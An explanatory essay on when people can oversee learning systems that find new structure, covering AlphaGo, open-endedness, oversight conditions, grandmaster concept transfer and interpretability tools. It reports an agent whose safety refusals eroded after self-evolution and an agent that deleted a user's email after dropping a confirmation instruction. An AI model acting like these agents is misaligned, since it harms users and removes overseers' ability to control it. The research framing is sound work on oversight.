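# When can people oversee a learning system that discovers new structure?

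## What counts as new structure, and what does overseeing it require?

A learning system, or learner, is a machine whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Learners can find concepts, strategies and methods that nobody taught them. Human oversight of a learner means knowing enough about what it does, and having enough power over it, to prevent or correct unacceptable behaviour. Oversight gets harder when the people in charge must judge discoveries that are new to them as well.

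The best-known example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its March 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's own account of the match, puts the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

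If a panel of experts had been able to veto AlphaGo's moves, it would probably have rejected Move 37, and it would have been wrong. Such a mistake hardly matters in Go, because the rules settle who won within a few hours and a lost game injures nobody. With a new drug, or a change to software that other people depend on, finding out whether it works can take much longer and can harm people.

### How a learner comes to hold things nobody put there

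AlphaGo's skill came from two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that estimated who was winning. A neural network is a very large formula built from simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable strength (a weight), adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure the error with a score (the loss), and let an algorithm adjust all the weights slightly to lower that score. The engineers choose the layout and the loss, but the algorithm sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large model.

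The numbers in a network's middle layers are its internal representation of the input. In a network for recognising images, early layers come to respond to edges and later ones to faces, though no engineer wrote a rule for either. A Go network likewise represents the board using whatever features help it predict the winner. Some of these features may not match any concept that human players have, and the training procedure doesn't identify which ones do.

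AlphaGo began by imitating expert games and then played against versions of itself. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever brought more reward. Imitation keeps a learner close to what people already do, but reinforcement learning strengthens a winning move even if people never play it. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, used no human games, and became stronger still.

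Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn first by predicting text and then from feedback on their answers. They are a type of foundation model, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses, often through further training called fine-tuning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a store of notes, so that it can act over many steps.

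New structure is a concept, strategy, representation or result that a learner uses and that its overseers neither supplied nor already had. Move 37 was a new strategy, and Hassabis compares it with a new result, the method for multiplying matrices that the company's coding agent AlphaEvolve later found. Whether either is new depends on what a person already knows. For example, a professional who has studied the 2016 games no longer finds Move 37 strange.

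### Novel and learnable, but to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, built that relativity into a definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, papers, programs or successive versions of a policy. An observer keeps a statistical model that predicts later artifacts from those seen so far, and a loss measures how badly each prediction misses. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss on artifact number T when the observer has seen only the first t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. Novelty means:

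for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however far ahead an artifact lies, a less predictable one comes after it. Not every artifact has to be a surprise. Learnability means:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the artifact stays fixed and the history grows. The more of the past the observer has seen, the better the prediction.

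Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after reading ten papers the student would predict the twentieth with an error of 4 and the fortieth with an error of 7. Novelty requires this kind of rise. Learnability requires that further reading reduce the error, as it would if reading up to the thirtieth paper lowered the error on the fortieth to 5. The learnability condition is strict, because one confusing paper that made the student's predictions worse would violate it. Hughes and colleagues therefore mention a weaker version in which such setbacks need only be improbable.

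Two imaginary televisions illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows pure random noise. An observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that nothing on the screen changes the observer's model. The individual dots remain unpredictable, but their average unpredictability stays constant, so the noise lacks novelty. Somebody keeps switching the second television to arbitrary new channels. Each switch may bring a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

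Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as much as on the system. A mouse watching a machine that keeps designing aircraft would find the designs novel but could not learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them surprising and could learn from them, so the machine is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien with vast aerospace knowledge could analyse every design and might find none of them new. Whether AlphaGo's successive policies are learnable also depends on who is observing. Hughes and colleagues argue that they were novel and learnable for experts, because experts improved by studying them while the program kept finding policies that beat even those who had studied. For an average player, the policies stop being learnable at some point because the play becomes too strange to imitate.

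The observer also chooses the loss, which determines what counts as interesting. The research student, for example, ignores a paper's font and attends to its method. This freedom creates a risk for an overseer that the definition doesn't remove. Someone who scores a system only on its win rate can find it perfectly learnable and never notice what else it does.

Learnability can also end without any change in the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. Each article helps with later ones until the reader's memory fills up and they begin to forget. A reader who has forgotten the definition of a derivative will find the article on the chain rule harder, despite having read more articles. A machine with a larger memory could keep producing things that are novel and learnable by its own measure after no human could follow them.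 People extend their own limit by compressing what they know into theories, textbooks and notation that a community can share. Hughes and colleagues conclude that human observers must take precedence where safety is at stake. They also conclude, as a design goal, that a system worth building should be able to help its observers keep up with it. A system that people can no longer follow keeps running, even though it is no longer "open-ended" with respect to them.

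In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a different objection, that a stream of policies can be novel and learnable without the learner getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much information about its environment a learner needs to reach a given level of reward, and they call an environment open-ended if some learner can keep raising that amount at a steady rate. A row of eight slot machines is not open-ended, because identifying the best machine takes at most three bits and there is nothing useful to learn after that. Their example of an open-ended environment is essentially an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by an unknown amount when it is on. The average change is negative, but about one switch in six increases the reward, and there are always more switches to investigate.

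Their measure tracks useful discovery better than surprise does. But it doesn't include an observer, so it can't show whether anyone can follow what the learner finds. Hughes and colleagues' definition is more useful for oversight, despite what it leaves out.

### Predicting is not yet understanding

One omission is what the observer has gained when the loss goes down. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths very precisely as ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained why the paths were ellipses, and applied to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a network, like Kepler, predicted orbits accurately. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, the forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the model the network learned depended on how many past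 positions it took as input. It fitted ellipses when given a long history, but arrived at a Newtonian model when given only two positions. This makes sense, since two successive positions determine both where a planet is and how fast it is moving.

An overseer can be in Kepler's position, able to forecast a learner's next product but not to say why it takes that form. Accounts of understanding differ on whether such an overseer lacks understanding or only has less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reading of Aristotle on which understanding a thing requires grasping its cause or explanation. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends a view closer to that of Hughes and colleagues, on which understanding a domain means having a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress its data.

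The dispute matters less for oversight than it might seem, because both camps can accept the same test, the ability to answer what-if questions. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats this ability as a key indicator of scientific understanding, and *Why We Care About Understanding* also lists it as an indicator. An overseer needs to answer such questions, including what the system would do with a different tool, with nobody watching, or after a correction. The loss in Hughes and colleagues' definition, however, scores only predictions of artifacts that the system actually goes on to produce.

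Hughes and colleagues note that researchers who deliberately looked for weaknesses in reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, found ways to beat them at Go that were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A record of novel and learnable play had not shown how well the systems would handle positions that had not come up in that play.

### What an overseer needs besides a good view

The other omission is deliberate. Hughes and colleagues require that the observer not intervene on the system. An overseer has to be able to.

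Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person needs causal power and epistemic access to do that. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while with software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. A stop button that does not work is only what they call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.

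Their remaining conditions concern the overseer's own state. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, and a job can destroy it. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails regardless of what controls the person has. The overseer must also have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises an admissions system could override its decisions to make the outcome worse.

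On this account, an overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold, though each comes in degrees and how much is enough depends on the context. The first three together amount to moral responsibility. So a person who can neither understand nor stop a system is not morally responsible for what it does, even if their employer has put them in charge of it.

Later work mostly agrees. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring plus intervention, and they also argue that the capacity to intervene depends on both understanding and control. They add that the work is usually split among people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who watch for trends and retrain the system, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes an overseer as someone outside the normal chain of decisions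 who is prepared and able to monitor it and step in. A person who must sign off on every decision but merely rubber-stamps the output provides no meaningful oversight. This distinction matters in law because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems.

These accounts were developed for tasks where somebody already knows what a good answer looks like. In Gaube and colleagues' worked example, software flags bleeding in head scans, and a senior radiologist who knows what a haemorrhage looks like audits the diagnoses. Nobody in Seoul had comparable knowledge for judging Move 37. New structure therefore undermines epistemic access first, and can do so even when the stop button works and the overseer is alert and well-meaning.

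How bad this is depends on how much knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, and Hughes and colleagues require only that people at least partially understand the significance of what a system produces. That seems right but incomplete. A technician can know that a reaction is running too hot, and which valve to close, without knowing the chemistry. But the technician relies on somebody having already worked out that heat is the danger sign. With a new kind of product, nobody may have worked out what the danger signs are.

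### Why a safety judgement can expire

Suppose all four conditions hold today and the overseers, having examined a system's products, find them safe. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that for an open-ended system this judgement carries no guarantee for later products. Their formal statement fits the notation above. Let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer who has seen t artifacts expects from artifact T, and let ε be the most harm that anyone is prepared to accept. Certification fails over time if, for some t < T < T′,

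R(t, T) ≤ ε but R(t, T′) > ε

An earlier artifact passes and a later one does not, so approval of the first cannot stand in for approval of the second.

Both estimates in this formula come from the same observer at the same time. Strictly, then, the formula describes someone who could already have seen the later danger but mistakenly let one clearance cover everything. It leaves out a worse case, in which the observer at time t also rates the later artifact as harmless, and only greater knowledge or the harm itself shows otherwise. Novelty makes this case more likely, because the later artifacts include those that the observer's current model predicts least accurately.

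Neither version implies that harm must occur. A program that composed ever stranger melodies could remain novel and learnable forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their parallel condition on alignment, the agreement of a system's products with human values, does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because values have to be added separately. How often safety judgements go out of date has to be measured.

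In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B with requests for harmful code, and it refused 99.4% of them. They then let the agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs, during which it distilled strategies from its past attempts. With those strategies available, the agent refused only 54.4% of harmful requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent during the repairs, and the model's weights had not changed. In a separate experiment, they let smaller models train themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so there was no single moment at which an inspector could have caught the change.

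This evidence comes from one agent and one test of refusals, and the strategies in the agent's notes were hardly discoveries on the scale of Move 37. But it is enough to show that a safety result may not hold after the model's memory changes, because the result applies to the model and its memory together.

Causal power can also lapse. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident in which a user told an agent running on the software OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting. As the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction. The agent then began deleting the user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely.

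### What an overseer can try to bound

If overseers may understand a system only partly and their approval may expire, they have reason to set limits that do not depend on foreseeing each discovery. They can limit what the system affects, including the overseers themselves. A system that designs molecules has far less effect on the world if it cannot order their manufacture, however odd its designs. Overseers can also limit what information enters and leaves the system. Isolating the computer it runs on is not enough, because the system can still change the world through answers that people read and act on.

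Overseers can also try to keep the system's products comprehensible to people. Sheth and colleagues suggest complexity budgets, which would limit how much each artifact may differ from the one before so that human evaluation can keep up, though this might make the system less capable. Overseers can also restrict what the system may do, whether or not anyone understands its reasons. AlphaGo could only place a stone on an empty point or resign, so Move 37 was safe even if nobody understood it.

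## Can people learn concepts that a machine has found?

An overseer who lacks one of a machine's concepts could try to learn it. Go professionals have had years to get used to Move 37, but that was a single move, and everyone knew it was important. A network may contain many other concepts that nobody has noticed, and an overseer would have to find them before learning them.

AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing human play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for chess concepts that human players did not have. They then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

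### Finding concepts without knowing what to look for

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search, which uses the network's outputs to explore how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that a layer's units output for a given position. The layer they relied on most has 16,384 of these numbers. A list v, of the same length as the list of activations z, represents the concept. Multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results gives a score, v · z, which is higher when more of the concept is present.

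To find v without labels from people, they used the search. In each position, the search settles on a preferred line of play and also examines lines that it rates as worse. Suppose it prefers a line because that line increases some concept, such as the activity of the pieces. The score should then be higher along the preferred line than along a rejected one. Write z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) for the activations t moves into the preferred and rejected lines, and T for the length of the lines. The task is to:

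minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

The inequality is reversed when a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer had only three units, which output 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 4, 3 and 1 in the rejected line. The vector (0, 1, 0), which counts only the second unit, would meet the condition because 5 is more than 3. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most entries of v to zero, which strips out irrelevant detail. As written, a vector of all zeros would also meet every condition, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. One pair of lines still leaves many possible answers, so the researchers added rejected lines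 that branch off at later moves.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) first tested its method on concepts that people already have names for. Vectors for the different chess pieces met their conditions on 99% of test data, compared with 92% for themes from a set of strategy puzzles and 76% for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish. Strengthening a theme's vector inside AlphaZero's network also made AlphaZero better at that theme's puzzles, which suggests that the network uses these vectors when it chooses a move.

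The method produces many vectors when it is run without labels, and many of them represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one whose first choice of move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

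The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. In the main layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857, so AlphaZero's play may contain something that human play lacks. They then rebuilt each concept vector from the directions found in human games, and again from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

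The novelty score compares games, which is an imperfect way to compare knowledge because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any complex chess idea is likely to be related to known ones and that judging its novelty is partly subjective.

### What four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers decided at random which positions came before the lesson and which came after. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. No one named or described the concepts to the players.

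| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The published table lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 out of 16.) They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because even the most uniform results that fit these counts give about 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero.

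In one position, the grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. A grandmaster who studied a different concept, giving up a pawn to gain space, found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed its move in a new position afterwards.

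Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters. They trained the student network on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests, so practice alone might explain part of the gain. The lesson may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unobvious moves all the time. Differences in difficulty between puzzles could also matter, since each player solved only about a dozen per test. However, the scoring may have hidden some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

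Even if the gains are real, the players learned to find certain moves. An overseer also needs to be able to say what the concept is and when it would fail, which the players did not have to do. The researchers describe the concepts tentatively themselves, and they suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. This would let people ask the what-if questions that matter for oversight.

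### What Go professionals picked up

The evidence from Go comes from records of professional play, not a controlled lesson. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) rated more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much worse each move was than the program's own choice. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, the first move in a game to depart from recorded play was on average 0.61 percentage points worse, in chance of winning, than other moves. Afterwards, it was only about 0.09 points worse.

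At least some of what the professionals learned from the programs carried over to new positions, so they were not only repeating memorised moves. Their play improved even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games had entered a sequence with no precedent in the records.

An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), offers a clue to how they learned it. It examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players. For 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, players could study its published games, but their own play barely improved. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero came out, which showed the chances of winning in any position and how the program would answer any alternative move. The quality of the first 50 moves then rose markedly, though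 moves 51 to 140 showed no such gain. Professionals doing military service without access to the programs did not improve.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning and not just its actions. The evidence doesn't quite establish that, because Leela Zero also gave players an unlimited supply of examples and a strong practice partner. It displayed numbers and continuations, without any stated principles. Players may have improved because they could finally test their own ideas.

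The gain was also modest. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci) summarises earlier research on Go in which the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained more. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found the largest improvements early in the game. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win fewer than one game in a thousand against AlphaGo Zero.

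Limited working memory may be one reason the gap remains. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one place affects several others. By this measure, professional games became more complex between 1980 and 2026 and came closer to those of strong programs. The rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. In balanced positions, people made more errors as the fights accumulated, while the programs' errors seemed to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people settle weak groups early because their working memory is limited. If so, a player can understand why a program leaves five fights open and still be unable to play that way.

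Learning from machines may also make people more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. This can be consistent with the finding of greater novelty, because players can abandon old openings and still converge on the same new ones. The loss of diversity matters for oversight because overseers who all learn from one system may pick up its blind spots too. Superhuman Go programs have had weaknesses that amateurs could exploit.

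### Concepts that might stay out of reach

The chess and Go results show that people can learn some of the concepts a machine uses, but they leave open whether people could learn all of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) divides the concepts a machine can use into three groups. The first group contains concepts a person already understands. The second contains concepts a person does not yet understand but could acquire with effort, good explanations or a suitable translation. The third contains "alien concepts", which affect what the machine does but which people fundamentally cannot comprehend.

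Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to the behaviour of generally intelligent neural networks, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, given enough time and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They argue that interpretability research, the study of what a trained network computes, depends on something like this conjecture, but they offer no argument that it is true.

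Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. By analogy, perhaps any mind that can form general explanations can understand any other such mind. The weakness of this analogy is that a person can simulate a process without understanding it. Given enough time and paper, someone could carry out every multiplication in AlphaZero's network and still not know why it sacrificed its queen.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report on programs that design physics experiments. One program found a new way to entangle photons (link their states so that measurements on them are correlated). Designs of this kind usually take weeks to understand, but the researchers understood this one and could reuse the idea. Another program found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a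 year of analysis, the researchers could calculate what these designs would do but could not see why they worked.

Half a year of failure doesn't show that a concept is beyond human understanding, since somebody may explain the detectors next year. This makes the strong form of the conjecture hard to refute. A critic would have to show that some concept is essential to a system's behaviour and that no explanation could make it understandable to people. The weak form is easier to test, at least for a particular network. Researchers could build an account of the network using only concepts that people have demonstrably learned, then measure how much of its behaviour the account predicts in new situations and after deliberate changes to its activations. A high share across many networks would support the conjecture, while a large remainder that persisted through years of better teaching would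 count against it.

Some existing evidence is favourable. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This suggests that the game itself leads very different learners to similar ideas. But a search for human concepts can't show how much else AlphaZero represents. The grandmaster study can't show this either, because its researchers looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction and discarded every concept that they could not teach to another network. These restrictions would probably have excluded an alien concept before any grandmaster saw it.

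Chess is also an unusually easy field to teach in. The rules are fixed, and a far stronger player is always available to supply the right answer. The pupils had spent their lives studying the game, and they saw the same board as the machine. Schut and colleagues relied on their pupils' ability to pick up a pattern from a few positions, so they did not need a new language, but they accept that other fields may need one. A biologist studying a network trained on proteins may have no source of right answers and no comparable store of worked examples.

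### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that existing words carry human concepts, so using them to describe a machine's concept will distort it. They propose a language of new words that people and machines would share, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and others for human concepts that machines need to learn. Each word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise.

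In their experiments, they added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. One learned word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers more varied. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English. They then tested each explanation by giving it to a model in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed this test even though they seemed, to a human reader, unrelated to the concept.

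These experiments mostly tested the easier direction, in which a model learns a word for a human concept such as length or variety. To show that new words help people learn, researchers would need to give people the name of a concept that only the machine has, along with some examples, and test them on new cases against a group that saw only the examples. The explanations that worked only for machines are a reason for caution, because a word can also reliably steer a model without anybody knowing what it means.

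### Compression and pace

In the successful cases, people could grasp the idea from a modest number of examples and apply it to new ones. This is possible only if the concept is compressible, meaning that something much shorter than a full list of cases captures what they have in common. Whether a person can compress it depends partly on notation. Krenn and Champion describe an algorithm called Theseus, which represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs and removes everything inessential. When it solved a problem about entangling qubits, the simplest quantum systems, the researchers saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to more complex systems. No one has yet found such a simplification for the detectors.

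Krenn and Champion would like to build a "Teacher AI" that explains discoveries, draws diagrams and sets exercises to check the student's understanding. Language models can already justify surprising actions in English, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that this may speed up human learning. An overseer would need to test such lessons, because an explanation can be easy to follow without being the real reason for what the system did. The exercises would help only if someone could mark them independently of the teacher. This is possible for the detectors, since separate software can confirm what a design does, much as a proof checker can confirm an AI-written proof that nobody understands.

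Good lessons are not enough if a system discovers concepts faster than people can learn them. Suppose it finds one important new concept a week and its overseers need six weeks to learn each one. After a year they will have learned about nine and will be more than 40 behind. They could learn faster, divide the work among more people or slow the system down. They could also skip the least important concepts, but they would have to choose which to skip before understanding them.

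## How much of what a network has learned can be read from its insides?

Researchers have to find a machine's concept inside the network before they can teach it to people. They can copy every weight, record every activation, change any number and run the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it paradoxical that scientists rarely have such complete access to what they study, yet the full list of numbers doesn't explain what the network is doing. The numbers have no labels, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

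### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 labelled datasets. For one dataset, the probe had to tell which newspaper headlines had run on the front page. The researchers ran each headline through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. The researchers fitted these weights without changing the language model.

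A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Probes also depend on labels, so they can only find properties that somebody has already thought of.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rests on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, spread across many units. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and writes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

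x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, the d's are the learned directions, which stay the same for every input, and the z's say how much of each direction is present. Write x̂ for the sum on the right. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term pushes most of the z's to zero, and a larger λ strengthens this push.

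As an invented example, suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is exactly 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. The weights add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower when only the third direction is used. With λ = 0.1, the best weight is 4.95 rather than 5, because the smaller weight reduces the penalty term by more than it increases the error term. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of the largest weights and setting the rest to zero.

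The result is a set of numbered directions without names. A person or another language model names a direction by finding what the inputs that activate it most seem to have in common. Kantamneni and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this, and it labelled one direction "mentions of living rooms". The method works here because the labeller already has the concept of a living room. If the inputs share something that nobody has a word for, the label may be vague or wrong.

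Causal interventions test whether a direction affects a network's output. Researchers can remove the direction from the activations (ablation), strengthen it, or copy activations from one run of the network into another (patching), and see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recommends checking whether removing a direction named for a concept removes that concept from the model's answers, whether activating the direction alone produces the concept, and whether the direction affects anything else. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output before anyone knows what the direction means, but the researcher still has to decide which changes in the output to look for.

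The induction head, a component found in many language models, is a well-known case of successful interpretation. If a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B again, the component retrieves what followed the earlier B and makes C more likely as the next token. This explanation is short and predicts what the component will do with new text. But Barez and colleagues report that later work suggests the computation is spread across a wider circuit of interacting features.

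### What the dictionaries leave out

Few parts of a large model can be described so neatly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million directions for OpenAI's model GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, where deleting the activations counts as 0% and reconstructing them perfectly counts as 100%. An overseer who saw only the 98.2% score could easily think that almost nothing was missing.

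*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error that sparse autoencoders leave, so the error is not random noise. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so increasing their size may not remove it.

Related tools called transcoders imitate what part of a network does to its input, instead of describing the activations at one point. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues discuss, researchers replaced such parts with transcoders throughout an 18-layer model. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. For a single prompt, researchers can make the two models match exactly by adding correction terms and holding some internal values at those of the original model. But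 the correction terms then supply whatever the transcoders did not reproduce.

A named direction can also fail to activate on some cases that fit its name. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a more specific direction for that word activates instead. Someone who relied on the general direction to detect words that start with S would miss those cases without any warning.

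In 2025, sparse autoencoders also did poorly in tests against ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from the 16 or 128 dictionary directions that differed most between the two classes of examples, and tested whether adding these probes to a researcher's existing methods improved results. With plenty of data, the procedure for selecting among the methods chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoders also gave no consistent advantage when training sets had as few as two examples, when classes were as rare as 5%, or when up to half of the labels were flipped. They often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language.

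Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Simple probes worked better than sparse autoencoders and took less compute, and the team made basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority.

These tests favour probes in one respect, because each task came with labels for a known concept, which an overseer looking for new structure doesn't have. The results are a good reason to use a probe for a known danger, but they don't show whether a dictionary can help people find an unknown one. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks.

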